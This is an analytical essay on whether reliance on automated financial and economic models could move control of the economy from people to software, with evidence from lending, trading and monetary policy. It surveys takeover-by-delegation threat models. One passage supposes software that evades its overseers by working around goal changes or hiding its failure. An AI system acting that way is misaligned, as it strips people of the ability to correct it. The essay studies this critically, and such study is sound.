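# Whether growing reliance on automated financial models could shift control of the economy to software

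## The argument and the systems it is about

A financial model is a computer program that turns data into a forecast, a price, a risk estimate or a decision about money. Banks use them to decide who gets a loan, fund managers use them to choose shares, and card companies use them to stop suspicious payments. In 1950 people did nearly all of this work by hand. By early 2017 algorithms handled over half of the trading volume in US shares, according to *The Financial World of AI* (Davey, 2017), an article for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology.

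Some writers on the risks of AI see the start of something larger in this history. Each time a program gets better at a financial task, the people responsible for the task have a reason to give it more of the work. If that goes on for long enough, control of the economy could pass from people to software. In numbered form the argument runs:

- P1: Commercial incentives keep improving financial and economic models.
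- P2: As models improve, firms and public bodies delegate more decisions to them.
- P3: Those who delegate lose the practical ability to understand, correct or withdraw the decisions.
- P4: These losses add up, across the economy, to a shift of control that is hard to reverse.
- Conclusion: Control of the economy could pass by degrees from people to software without anyone choosing it.

To delegate a decision is to give it to another party, here a program, while keeping the legal right to take it back. Because of that right, P3 does not follow from P2. A saver who lets an automated service pick her shares has delegated the choice, and she can close the account tomorrow. A trading firm whose program sends thousands of orders a second has the same legal right, but nobody at the firm can look at an order before it goes out. The argument works only if cases like the trading firm's are common.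 P4 also requires that the firms be unable to switch their programs off, perhaps because their competitors would not switch off theirs. A thousand firms that could each switch off a program tomorrow have lost very little control.

The word "software" in the conclusion also obscures some uncertainty about who or what would gain control. If people in general lost control, it might pass to the programs, to the firms that own them, or to nobody, and evidence for one of these outcomes is often poor evidence for the others.

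### The kinds of system

The oldest of the systems in question is the statistical credit score. Fair, Isaac and Company, a Californian firm, began selling scorecards to lenders in the late 1950s. A statistician takes the records of past borrowers, notes which of them repaid, and fits weights to facts that the lender knew when they applied, such as income or years at the same address. A common modern form is the logistic regression

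$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_nx_n$$

where $p$ is the probability that the applicant repays, the $x$ terms are the facts about the applicant and the $b$ terms are the fitted weights. The lender then picks a cut-off. If a good loan earns $g$ and a bad one loses $L$, lending pays on average when $p$ is above $L/(L+g)$. With a gain of 100 dollars and a loss of 900, the lender should refuse anyone whose chance of repaying is below 90 per cent. So the program supplies the probability, a manager sets the cut-off, and the clerk who used to read the application has nothing left to decide.

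Engineers build an expert system by interviewing specialists and writing down their judgement as if-then rules, which the program chains together to reach a recommendation. Expert systems were the commercial form of AI in the 1980s, and financial firms were eager customers. Syntelligence, another Californian company, sold an "Underwriting Advisor" to insurers and a "Lending Advisor" to banks. American Express built the Authorizer's Assistant for charges it could not approve or refuse through its ordinary checks, such as an unusually large purchase by a customer with a short history. The program gathered the account records, applied rules drawn from the company's best credit authorisers, and recommended approval or refusal to an employee, who made the final decision.

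Enthusiasm for expert systems faded around the end of that decade. Interviewing experts took a long time, and somebody had to revise the rules by hand whenever the business changed. Expert systems therefore fit P1 badly, because each improvement required more expert labour. But a manager who disliked a decision could find the rule behind it and delete it, an advantage that many later systems lack.

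In algorithmic trading, a program chooses the timing, size or price of orders. The most ordinary use is execution. If a pension fund wants to sell a million shares, a single order would push the price down, so its broker's program splits the order into small pieces and places them over the day. In high-frequency trading (HFT), the program buys and sells within fractions of a second to profit from very small price differences. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan whom Davey interviewed, says autonomous trading programs are difficult to control because they respond at unprecedented speed, their owners can copy them on a large scale, they act independently, and they adapt to their environment. The pension fund's execution program is fast but has hardly any independence, since a person has already decided what to sell and how much.

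Machine-learning models derive their rules from data. Programmers specify a goal, such as predicting tomorrow's prices with the smallest error, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to meet it. In January 2016 the Hong Kong company Aidyia launched a hedge fund that traded stocks this way. According to Trusted Insight, the fund's program identified and executed all its trades without human intervention. It combined several forms of AI, including one inspired by genetic evolution and another based on probabilistic logic. "If we all die," said Ben Goertzel, the company's chief scientist, "it would keep trading." The Lowdown Blog's *The Rise of the Artificially Intelligent Hedge Fund* (2016) reports a first-day return of 2 per cent on an undisclosed sum, which is statistically worthless, as the article largely concedes. Goertzel's remark can suggest more independence than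 the program had, because he and his colleagues meant to go on modifying it. Aidyia's delegation of every trade is a nearly pure case of P2, but it is not clear that P3 held.

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as placing orders or making payments, under authority someone has given it. Most recent agents run on large language models, so a user can give an instruction in ordinary words and the system works out the steps. In April 2025 Mastercard announced Agent Pay, which lets an agent buy things for a cardholder, within permissions the cardholder sets, using a payment credential tied to that agent. A trading algorithm can only send orders to an exchange, while an agent with a web browser and a means of payment can do whatever those two tools allow.

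### Economic models

Central banks and finance ministries rely on a different kind of system, the economic model, which represents the relations between large aggregates such as output, prices, employment and interest rates. Economists use it to forecast these aggregates or to work out what a policy would do. The Federal Reserve's FRB/US, in use since 1996, is a set of equations for the behaviour of American households, firms and financial markets. Staff enter assumptions, such as paths for the oil price and interest rates, and the model calculates paths for inflation and unemployment. A committee then debates the results and votes on interest rates, which the program has no means of changing.

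A model that trades or lends acts directly, by placing an order or making a loan. Its developers can also correct it against far more outcomes than they could a model of the whole economy. A large lender sees many thousands of loans succeed or fail every year, while statisticians publish only four quarterly figures for economic output, which they later revise. Evidence that trading programs have improved is therefore weak evidence that economic models have, and P1 needs separate support for each.

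Delegation would also look different, because a central bank can delegate decisions to its model without connecting the model to anything. If committee members voted year after year exactly as the forecast implied because none felt able to dispute it, the committee would in substance have handed the decision to the model, even though the minutes would still record a vote.

### Where the argument comes from

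The fear that machines might come to rule mankind dates back at least to the 1860s, when the novelist Samuel Butler warned of it. Isaac Asimov applied it to the economy in "The Evitable Conflict", a story in his 1950 collection *I, Robot*. In the summary by Deseret News (2026), supercomputers called the Machines run the world economy of 2052 and have ended famine and unemployment, but small faults begin to appear. According to Asimov Reviews, people had handed over control because the economy was too difficult to manage, and the robot expert Susan Calvin concludes that the faults do not matter, since the Machines know what they are doing. The modern argument differs from Asimov's story because it concerns a transfer of control that nobody knowingly decides to make.

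An early illustration of P3 appears in Robert Macmillan's 1956 book *Automation: Friend or Foe?*, which Rough Type quotes. A sage can make clay servants, which grow quickly. When each one is as tall as he is, he turns it back to dust by writing the word DEAD on its forehead. One day he forgets, and by the time he notices, the servant has grown too tall. Writing the word would still work, but he can't reach the servant's forehead, and it kills him.

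Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people may well be able to understand any machine they build eventually, but not always in time. A machine that works faster than its operators can finish a task before they understand how it did it, so their criticism comes too late to be useful. Wiener adds that with automatic programming, designers also lose their grasp of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions. His example was the draughts-playing programs of the day, which, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the person who had programmed them.

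Wiener also saw that an operator needs information as much as a switch. He compares the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position. His business example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner is bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have stopped the line on any day in those six months, so P3 does not depend on the speed of the trading floor. This matters because the argument is also supposed to cover lending and monetary policy. Wiener gives little reason, however, why the owner would go on delegating after a scare like that.

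Most of the argument was in print by 1995. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician whose mail bombs killed three people, argued in his manifesto that people would let machines make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions would bring better results. Eventually the decisions that kept society running would be too complex for people to make intelligently, and people would depend on the machines so heavily that turning them off would amount to suicide. He also considered the possibility that a small elite would keep control of the machines and, through them, of everyone else. The Washington Post published the manifesto in September 1995, and Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, quoted the passage in *Wired* in April 2000. Woudhuysen's *Tidings of Joy (NOT)* gives both dates. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) complained that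 sensationalists had focused on the extract, when Joy's main worry was self-replicating technology. Kaczynski's version includes P2, P3 and P4, but he didn't explain why the machines would keep getting better, and he gave no evidence.

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued that market forces would produce humanlike AI within decades. According to The Futurist (1999), he imagined fully automated corporations that compete for market share and that people own "only nominally".

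*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a long survey that first appeared as a technical report in July 2013, contains the version of the argument closest to finance. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that performs at or above the human level across a wide range of domains. The survey describes two routes to catastrophe. The first is a sudden jump in the number or intelligence of AGIs. The second is gradual and follows the argument of P1 to P4 in brief. AGIs start out as obedient tools, make a growing number of decisions because they do the work better or more cheaply, and become ever harder to replace.

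Some researchers had suggested making AI safer by building an "Oracle AI", a system that only answers questions and leaves every action to people. In their survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that its owners would be tempted to let it act, and they point to high-frequency trading programs, which decide within fractions of a second, "far too fast to keep humans in the loop". Because trading programs gain from both greater speed and more sources of knowledge, Sotala and Yampolskiy expect markets to adopt most advances toward general AI quickly, with little chance for a person to vet each decision. They also cite military cases, including missile-defence systems that give a human operator only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. They conclude from these examples that autonomous systems will probably come to dominate any broad domain with "high stakes, adversarial decision making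 and a need to act rapidly", and that people whose opponents are also automating may have little choice but to give up more control.

This is a strong claim, and in finance only trading supports it. HFT meets all the conditions at once, as missile defence does, but much of the economy does not. A mortgage application can wait a few days, and the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee normally meets eight times a year, with no opponent racing it to a decision. The trading programs also have a narrow role. They choose orders within a strategy and a budget that people have set, so their dominance of millisecond trading is little evidence of who decides whether the firm trades at all.

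Sotala and Yampolskiy also describe a slower mechanism, which may matter more for the rest of finance. Even where a person must approve each decision, that person may lack the time, motivation or confidence to check the advice. They cite the worry that doctors could come to trust APACHE, a computer system that advises them, so much that following its recommendations becomes routine and disputing them becomes difficult. The system would then in effect determine clinical decisions. They add that bureaucrats already follow procedures to the letter to escape blame, and that following a machine's recommendation would protect them even better. The worry about APACHE is a prediction, however, and they do not report that it came true.

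*Ascended Economy?*, a 2016 essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex, imagines the full automation of a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The company replaces its inventor with an algorithm that optimises battery designs, its workers with robots and its chief executive with a business-running program. Each step makes sense as a way to increase profit. An algorithm-run venture fund then becomes the owner, and the customers are other automated companies, which need batteries for the trucks that carry their raw materials. If the same happened everywhere, algorithm-run banks would lend to algorithm-run firms, and the economy could grow indefinitely without serving anyone.

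Alexander then raises an obvious objection to his own argument. The first companies have to sell to people, later companies sell to those companies, and people put up the original money, so people should remain "the stockholders of last resort". He can see this failing only by accident. Two automated firms might fall into a closed loop, one turning steel into mining robots and the other turning mining robots into steel. He recalls two bidding algorithms that drove the price of a book on fly genetics above 20 million dollars. Or, if a hundred firms stand between a mine and a consumer and each makes something slightly different from what the next one needs, production might gradually lose its connection to what people want. His example comes from finance, where people had thought of building floating platforms halfway between New York and London to gain a slight time advantage in arbitrage.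 He was not sure whose needs that would serve.

Alexander did not expect the future his essay describes, because he thought superintelligent AI would arrive abruptly and overtake it. A reader who signed himself Graeme objected that the process can move only as fast as people put AIs in charge of things, which leaves time to do something else. That seems right, and it makes the argument depend mainly on P2. Alexander's reassurance that a stockholder of last resort still owns the economy is also weaker than it looks, because an owner can have no practical say in it, as Moravec's "only nominally" already implied.

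Later writers have mostly widened the argument. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) applies it to companies, governments and militaries, which might have to cut back on expensive human checking of AI decisions or lose to rivals that do. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) repeats Sotala and Yampolskiy's line about people having fewer chances to intervene in time. The thesis of gradual disempowerment extends the same reasoning from the economy to the state and culture.

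People often raise two objections to the argument. The first is that people watch these systems, approve or correct what they do, and can shut them down, so supervised delegation does not shift control. The second is that someone is always accountable for the losses, as a startup founder told Sotala in a 2016 forum exchange, and people who will be held accountable for a decision do not give it to a machine they cannot trust.

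## What it would mean for software to control an economy

Both objections depend on what counts as control. If control is the legal right to decide, the argument fails, because no program has that right. Owners, managers and officials have it today and would still have it at the end of the process, just as people still own Moravec's automated corporations. The argument can work only if control means something people could lose while keeping every right they now have.

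### Formal and real authority

Economists already distinguish between formal authority, the right to make a decision, and real authority, effective control over it (Aghion and Tirole, *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, 1997). Real authority belongs to whoever's judgement people actually follow. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but top executives may dominate the board, and often rubber-stamp the projects that their own divisions propose.

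In Aghion and Tirole's model the gap comes from information. A superior and her subordinate must choose one of several projects, which look identical to anyone who has not investigated them. Some would do serious damage, so a blind choice is worse than doing nothing. The subordinate investigates, and with probability $e$ he finds out what every project is worth. The superior investigates too, and succeeds with probability $E$. If she succeeds, she picks the project that is best for her, worth $B$, whatever he recommends. If she fails, her best course is to accept his recommendation. His favourite may not be hers, but on average it is worth $\alpha B$ to her, where $\alpha$ is a number above 0 and no greater than 1 that measures how well their interests agree. Her expected payoff is

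$$EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g(E)$$

where $g(E)$ is what her own investigation costs her. The subordinate has real authority whenever he is informed and she is not, which happens with probability $(1-E)e$. He never has formal authority, since she could overrule him every time.

She goes on investigating until a little more of it costs as much as it gains her, which is the point where

$$(1-\alpha e)B = g'(E)$$

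The left-hand side shrinks as $e$ and $\alpha$ grow. In other words, the better the subordinate is, the less it pays to check him.

Suppose the subordinate is a program and, for illustration, that checking costs the superior $BE^2/2$. With a mediocre program, for which $e$ and $\alpha$ are both 0.5, she checks hard enough to learn the answer 75 per cent of the time and follows the program blindly in 12.5 per cent of cases. If an upgrade raises both numbers to 0.9, she learns the answer 19 per cent of the time and follows the program blindly in 73 per cent of cases. No contract or job description has changed, and her expected payoff has risen from about $0.53B$ to $0.83B$, so she has no reason to object to the upgrade.

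This explains how P2 could lead to P3 without anyone making a mistake. Aghion and Tirole find the same drift when a superior has too many subordinates to watch and when a decision is urgent, and both conditions apply to the managers of a high-frequency trading firm.

The analogy is imperfect because a human subordinate has interests of his own, such as perks and a career. Much of the model concerns how he puts in more effort when his boss overrules him less, whereas a program searches equally hard either way. For a program, $\alpha$ has to measure how well the goal its programmers specified matches what the firm wants. If they scored it on this year's loan volume, it will favour loans that go bad next year. Aghion and Tirole also use "delegation" to mean giving away formal authority itself, so in their terms a firm that lets a program decide but keeps the right to take the decision back has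 not delegated.

### Four tests

The superior in the example has given up real authority in most cases, but she could start checking again tomorrow. It would be odd to say that she had lost control. Four tests help to separate her position from a worse one. People still control a decision that they have delegated to a program if:

- they set its goal, and can change it;
- they understand it well enough to tell whether it is serving that goal;
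- they can reverse what it does before the harm is done;
- they can stop delegating at a cost they can bear.

All four are matters of degree. The understanding test requires people to know enough to notice when something has gone wrong. They don't have to follow every calculation, since that standard would rule out most useful software and most human experts. Wiener's bottle-factory owner failed this test. A more extreme failure is what the economist Markus Brunnermeier calls asymmetric understanding, in which AI agents can anticipate people but people cannot reliably anticipate the agents.

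Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement called "contingent delegation", which bears on the reversal and stopping tests. The subordinate starts a project without approval, and the superior can pay to halt it later. She will do so only if the project is losing her more than halting it costs. If halting costs 50,000 dollars, she knowingly accepts any mistake that loses her less than that. So as intervening becomes more expensive, she gradually loses control, long before intervention becomes impossible.

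### Hard cases

An index fund's program buys whatever the index lists, in the listed proportions, and no employee of the fund judges whether a company deserves the money. The fund nevertheless passes all four tests. Savers chose it to match the market, anyone can understand the rule, and savers can sell within a day or so. The program has no real authority, because it has no judgement for anyone to follow. If anyone has real authority over the purchases, it is the people who compile the index, such as the committee that picks the members of the S&P 500, so automation here has moved influence from one group of people to another.

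A lender whose staff approve every recommendation of a credit model is harder to classify, because they may read each file and agree with the model, or they may sign without reading. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, but they warn that subordinates do not make proposals they expect to be refused. Similarly, a model trained on the staff's past decisions may have stopped recommending loans they would refuse, and a perfect approval record would then reflect the staff's own standards. A better check would be to include some plainly bad recommendations and see whether anyone rejects them. Even if nobody did, the lender could still pass the goal test, because a manager sets the cut-off. It would be more likely to fail the stopping test if it had dismissed everyone who knew how to judge an application.

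The trading firm fails the stopping test. It has a working switch to turn its algorithm off, but competitors would then take its business and it would not survive, so $c$ is roughly the value of the whole company. The managers would use the switch in a disaster that threatened to cost more than that, but not if the program merely took somewhat more risk than they like. The switch therefore gives them very little say over ordinary trading.

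It is less clear that the program has gained what the managers lost. It pursues the profit they told it to pursue, and competition prevents them from giving it up. A haulage company that gave up lorries would also go out of business, but its lorries do not control it. A government could also order all such firms to stop using these programs at the same time, so that none would lose business to the others. The public, acting together, may therefore still have an option that each firm alone has lost.

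The economist Milton Friedman, who blamed inflation on excessive growth of the money supply, wanted the Federal Reserve to increase the quantity of money by a steady 3 per cent a year. He told members of Congress in *Monetary Policy Structures* (1984) that a Fed that did so would be "a modest accounting agency" and that "you might as well replace it with a computer". He still held this view in one of his last interviews, which Mankiw quoted in *Mac or PC?* (2007), though he added that "it depends very much on how the computer is programmed". He conceded that a wise manager might occasionally do better than a fixed rate of growth, but said a computer would have done far better than the Fed did in the 1930s and in both world wars.

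Friedman wanted the computer because he thought people had too little control over money. He found it intolerable that a few unelected officials could cause a great inflation or a depression. His computer would multiply last year's money supply by 1.03, and the legislators who chose that number would hold all the real authority. By 1984 his ideal was a constitutional amendment that would freeze the stock of currency and bank reserves, leaving nothing for a Fed or a computer to decide. The amendment would be deliberately hard to reverse, but the restriction on later generations would come from the people who wrote it. Friedman also knew that a rule does not enforce itself. He told the Academy of Achievement in an interview that the problem was how to get the rule into law and make it in the board members' interest to follow it.

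A computer that worked out its own policy would be a different case. In *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Fernández-Villaverde doubted that a neural network, a kind of machine-learning model, could ever replace the Fed's rate-setting committee. His rule of thumb was that a complex network needs about ten million labelled examples, but there are only 292 reliable quarterly figures for US output from 1947 to 2019. This shortage matters less for systems that have already learned a lot from other data. His more lasting objection is that people base their decisions on what they expect policy to be, so a new policy changes the behaviour that the old figures recorded. This problem, known as the Lucas critique, affects any system that learns policy from history without a theory of why people behaved as they did.

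Somewhere between Friedman's computer and a free-thinking one is a central bank that follows a published interest-rate rule. The best known is the one John Taylor proposed in 1993:

$$i = 2 + \pi + 0.5(\pi - 2) + 0.5y$$

Here $i$ is the interest rate, $\pi$ is inflation and $y$ is the output gap, the percentage by which output exceeds what the economy can sustain. With no gap, the rule gives a rate of 4 per cent when inflation is 2 per cent, and 7 per cent when inflation is 4 per cent.

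A committee that always chose to follow the rule would have the same voting record as one that could not dispute its model's forecast. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed superior approves whatever is proposed, whereas an informed one may choose not to intervene because she benefits from a reputation for restraint. A committee that can work out the rule by hand, and follows it so that the public knows what to expect, is showing restraint and has kept real authority. But nobody can observe $y$, so somebody has to estimate it, usually with a model, and an estimate that is 2 points higher raises the rule's interest rate by 1 point. If the committee can't question that estimate, it has handed over part of the decision, even if the rule itself is simple.

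### Whether anyone controls a market economy

These cases concern single decisions, but an economy consists of an enormous number of them. A sceptic can object that nobody controls the economy as a whole even now, so there is no such control for software to take over.

The classic support for this is Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Hayek asked how a society can use knowledge that no single mind possesses, such as which machine is standing idle or which ship is sailing half empty. His answer was prices. If a source of tin disappears, or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises and users all over the world economise. So do the makers of substitutes, and of substitutes for the substitutes. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction "without an order being issued", and hardly any of them know the cause. Hayek thought this a marvel because it works without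 conscious control. He also quoted the philosopher Alfred Whitehead's view that civilisation advances by increasing the number of important operations people can perform without thinking about them.

Hayek is right that no one steers the economy, and the argument should not be read as a prediction that software will. But his account leaves people a great deal of influence. He describes competition as planning divided among many separate persons, with prices carrying information about ends "whose relative importance only these individuals know". The price of tin moves because people want things made of tin. People affect the outcome as buyers who can refuse a product, workers who can withhold their labour, and owners who decide where to invest. As voters, they can also change the laws that govern these activities. If people in general wanted something else, the outcome would be different.

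"Human control of the economy" can reasonably mean no more than that sensitivity to what people want, and people could lose some of it. Workers have influence because firms need them, and owners have it only if their managers or programs do roughly what they ask. If programs took over the buying and selling of tin, Hayek's mechanism would work as before, and the price would reflect whatever goals the programs had. Little would have changed as long as those goals came from people. Alexander's closed loop of steel and mining robots is the opposite case, in which prices coordinate production very well but nothing is produced for people.

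Fernández-Villaverde uses Hayek to argue that AI will not make central planning work, because the necessary information is scattered among people who have no incentive, and often no ability, to report it to a planner. This is a good reason to doubt that one program will ever run an economy, but a much weaker reason to doubt the argument of P1 to P4, which involves many programs, each inside a firm and using that firm's knowledge.

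### Models that change their markets

A model can also affect an economy even when no one has delegated a decision to it. Friedman described economic theory as an engine for analysing the world, not a photograph of it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie took the metaphor further in *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), which argues that financial economics changed the markets it was meant to describe. He calls this performativity, after the philosopher J. L. Austin's term for utterances such as "I apologise", which perform an action instead of reporting one. The claim has weaker and stronger versions. In the weakest, people in a market use a theory. In a stronger one, their use of it has some effect, and in a stronger one still, it makes the market more like the theory.

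MacKenzie's main example is the Black–Scholes–Merton model for pricing options. An option is a contract that gives its holder the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price up to a given date. The model appeared in 1973, the year the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened. A trader who knows the model's price can sell options priced above it and buy those priced below it, and if enough traders do this, actual prices move towards the model's. In *Constructing a market, performing theory* (2003), MacKenzie and Yuval Millo argued that the theory succeeded because of such trading and because changes in the market made its assumptions more accurate, not because it had discovered an existing pattern of prices. According to the CFA Institute's review of *Do Economists Make Markets?*, MacKenzie cites studies in which the model corrected systematic overpricing and its prices came to match real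 ones more closely.

The match did not last. Since the crash of October 1987, option prices have shown a "skew", a departure from the model's prices. The CFA Institute's review of MacKenzie's book says the skew did not exist before the crash. *On Performativity* (2017) takes the crash as proof that the model never became self-fulfilling. That may be right, but a model can move a market without making the market resemble it. In *Counterperformativity*, MacKenzie and Bamford describe how using a model can undermine its assumptions, and the crash is their prime example. The standard theory assumes that people can trade shares without affecting their price. Some investors who use it to limit their losses must sell more shares as prices fall, and if many do so together, their selling pushes prices down further.

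Healy points out in *MacKenzie's Engine* (2006) that the weak form of the claim is trivially true. Markets consist of what people do together, so any theory those people use will play some part in them. He contrasts the Chicago exchange with Halley's Comet, which would carry on without us. His complaint seems fair, and the stronger forms of the claim do need the kind of evidence that option prices provide. The contrast with the comet weakens as programs do more of the trading, though people still have to run the exchange and settle its accounts.

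Influence of this kind amounts to control, in the sense that matters here, only if it holds something to a goal when circumstances push it elsewhere. A thermostat controls a room's temperature because it turns up the heating when someone opens a window and brings the room back to the set temperature. A drought raises the price of wheat but does not control the wheat market, because it has no goal. The option formula had no goal for prices either, and when they diverged from its values in 1987, it did nothing to bring them back. A program trained to maximise profit does have a goal, and will change its orders to meet it. A model without a goal can still weaken people's control of a market by making it behave in ways that nobody wants or expects, but the model does not gain the control they lose.

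The night of the crash supports this reading. The Dow Jones had fallen 22.6 per cent, and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange was still waiting for about 400 million dollars in payments shortly before it was due to open. MacKenzie recounts that Leo Melamed, the exchange's leading figure, called an executive at Continental Illinois Bank and asked her to guarantee the balance. She said she could not. Then the bank's chairman happened to walk in and told her to go ahead. By Melamed's account, this was at 7.17 in the morning, three minutes before the opening. Models may have helped to cause the emergency, but a few people who knew one another had authority over how it ended.

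### Software, owners or nobody

Suppose nearly all of a country's mortgage lenders rely on scoring models from one supplier, and their staff approve whatever the models recommend. Applicants and loan officers have clearly lost influence. Who has gained it depends on what would happen if somebody wanted a different result.

If the supplier's directors decided to favour younger borrowers, and lending shifted accordingly, the software's owners would have control. They would pass all four tests, while their customers and the public would fail most of them. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) argues in *AI and the Economy* that economies of scale in AI may push in this direction by producing dominant firms with great economic and political influence. This would be a serious problem but an old kind, in which some people have power over others.

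The directors might instead be unable to act on their wish. Lenders would switch to a new supplier if the scores became less profitable, and investors would stop funding any lender that stayed. Everyone involved might prefer another arrangement, but no one could move first. Nobody would then be in control, as when the trading firm can't afford to use its switch. Goalless influence of MacKenzie's kind also leaves nobody in control.

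For software to be in control, the directors would have to change the models' goal and lending would have to keep serving the old one, because the system worked around the change or kept them from seeing that it had failed. People still set the goal at the lender and the trading firm described earlier, so neither is a case of control by software. A program can gain real authority over individual loans or trades without any of this, so evidence of such authority is consistent with all three outcomes.

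Aghion and Tirole suggest another way to identify who has real authority, which is to see whose favor people seek. Borrowers already keep their card balances low to get a better score from a credit-scoring formula. If they and their representatives also lobby the company that writes the formula, and the company can give them what they ask for, its owners are in charge.

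## Whether commercial incentives produce models good enough to decide

P1 is the claim that commercial incentives keep improving financial and economic models. The rest of the argument also requires the models to become good enough that a firm would do better to follow them than to follow its own staff. A model can meet that standard while still making many mistakes.

### What a better prediction is worth

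Suppose a better forecasting model raises a fund's return by a tenth of a percentage point a year. A fund that manages 10 billion dollars would gain 10 million dollars a year for as long as the model kept working. A fund with 10 million dollars would gain 10,000 dollars a year, which isn't enough to pay a programmer. The model costs about as much to build in either case, so the incentive to build it is strongest for firms that already control a lot of capital.

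Lenders have a similar incentive. *The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending*, a study of a large car-finance company, estimates that automated credit scoring raised profit by about $1,000 per loan. At that rate, a company making 50,000 loans a year would add $50 million to its annual profit.

The gain may not last once competitors have similar models. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz gave the standard explanation in 1980. In their model of a market, traders can pay a cost $c$ to learn something about what a share will eventually be worth. Traders who don't pay can still learn a little from the share's price, because the orders of informed traders move it. As more traders buy the information, the price gives more of it away and there is less to gain by paying. Traders stop buying it at the point where

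$$c = \frac{1}{2a}\ln\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u \mid P)}{\mathrm{Var}(u \mid \theta)}$$

Here $a$ measures how much traders dislike risk and $u$ is the share's eventual value. The top of the fraction is the uncertainty about $u$ for someone who sees only the price $P$, and the bottom is the uncertainty for someone who has bought the information $\theta$. If the price revealed everything, the two would be equal, the right-hand side would be zero, and nobody would pay for information. But then nobody would trade on the information, so the price couldn't reflect it. People who study a market must therefore be able to make some profit from it, though only enough to cover their costs.

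This does not refute P1. A trading firm that stops improving its model while its rivals keep improving theirs will lose money to them, so they may all keep spending even if none of them gets ahead. But it does make trading profits a poor measure of how good a model is. A program could forecast far better than anything available in 1990 and earn nothing extra, because every competitor has a similar one. Firms will also spend only so much, since a further improvement isn't worth paying for once prices reflect nearly all the information it would add.

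### Lending

The cleanest evidence comes from lending, because a lender can randomly assign applications to a program or a person and wait to see who repays. One of the ten largest car lenders in the United States did this after launching a system in 2013 to automate underwriting, the decision whether to lend and on what terms. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) analysed about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships, each with an even chance of going to the program or to a human underwriter. About 140,000 of them became loans.

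The human underwriters' loans earned a profit of 26.4 per cent, and the program's earned 2.7 percentage points more, an improvement of about a tenth. The program's borrowers were 1.6 points less likely to default, although they paid interest rates about 0.44 points higher. Jansen and colleagues had to estimate the profit on loans that were still running, but the gain was almost the same, at 2.8 points, on loans that had ended. These figures are per loan, so they don't show which side made more money in total.

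Better prediction explains only part of this gain. The lender had stricter rules for high-risk borrowers who wanted to borrow more than 125 per cent of the car's value. Its underwriters competed with other lenders for each loan and tended to approve risky borrowers just below that limit, where they could still offer a competitive rate. Among loans just below the limit, the program's default rate after three years was 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters'. So part of the gain came from avoiding the underwriters' incentives, and the lender might have achieved some of that more cheaply by changing how it paid them. On simple, low-risk loans, the underwriters and the program did about equally well, according to the 2025 version of *Rise of the Machines* in *Management Science*.

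The experiment also took place in fairly calm economic conditions. In *When Models Fail*, Khoei (2025) studied how automated car loans from Nissan Finance and Volkswagen Financial Services performed in the pandemic. The lenders had not assigned those loans at random, so Khoei compared borrowers just above and just below certain credit scores, such as 720 at Nissan, where the chance that a program handles an application jumps. Those borrowers are otherwise much alike. Khoei found no significant difference in performance between automated and human decisions before the pandemic. After it began, automated loans were 14.3 percentage points more likely to default within three years.

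That number is hard to believe, since only 2.7 per cent of the loans in the sample defaulted within three years. Crossing one of the lines changes the chance of automation by only about 8.5 percentage points. The method in effect divides a small difference in defaults by that small change, which magnifies any error more than tenfold. The direction of the result is more credible than its size, because the human underwriters made smaller and shorter loans than the programs did and lent less relative to each car's value. Khoei suggests that they could anticipate layoffs in badly hit industries, and that they discounted credit scores that looked healthy only because lenders had let people postpone their payments.

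Some useful information never reaches the model. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a Chinese small-business lender that relied on loan officers until 2020 and automated every decision from 2021. In mid-2023 it brought officers back, because regulators had capped its interest rates and it wanted a wider range of customers. Its model uses over 20,000 variables. An officer reads the model's recommendation, talks to the applicant online for about half an hour, and decides.

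Chen and colleagues compared the profit on the loans approved in 2024 with an estimate of what the model's terms would have earned. On average the officers increased profit, by more when they had noted facts such as whether the borrower's family would help, and by less when the borrower came from their own home town. The comparison covers only approved loans, so it can't measure what the lender lost when officers refused loans. Experiments on human overrides, including one by Costello, Down and Mehta with 428 lenders, suggest that people can sometimes improve on a credit model's advice.

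Even so, by the mid-2010s the car lender's program was good enough to decide on ordinary loans. It would have served the lender better than its staff did, though staff with better incentives, or a combination of the two, would have been better still.

### Trading

Trading results arrive much faster than loan defaults, but they are harder to interpret because they depend so much on luck. In October 2025 the research firm Nof1 gave six large language models $10,000 each to trade without human input for 17 days, according to Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reported that Alibaba's Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231, OpenAI's GPT-5 finished with $4,126, and four of the six models lost money. Nof1 cautioned that the early results "may be the result of luck", according to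 Asianet Newsable.

Later contests support that caution. ForkLog (2025) reported that a new version of xAI's Grok won the next Nof1 contest, gaining 12 per cent in two weeks. An older version had lost more than half its money in the first. Jiang, Li and colleagues, in *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?*, ran ten models in the currency market for six weeks. Qwen again did well, but DeepSeek, which had come second in the first Nof1 contest, made a substantial loss. The models and markets differed between contests, so these changes in rank don't prove that the results were random, but they do make it unwise to trust any single result.

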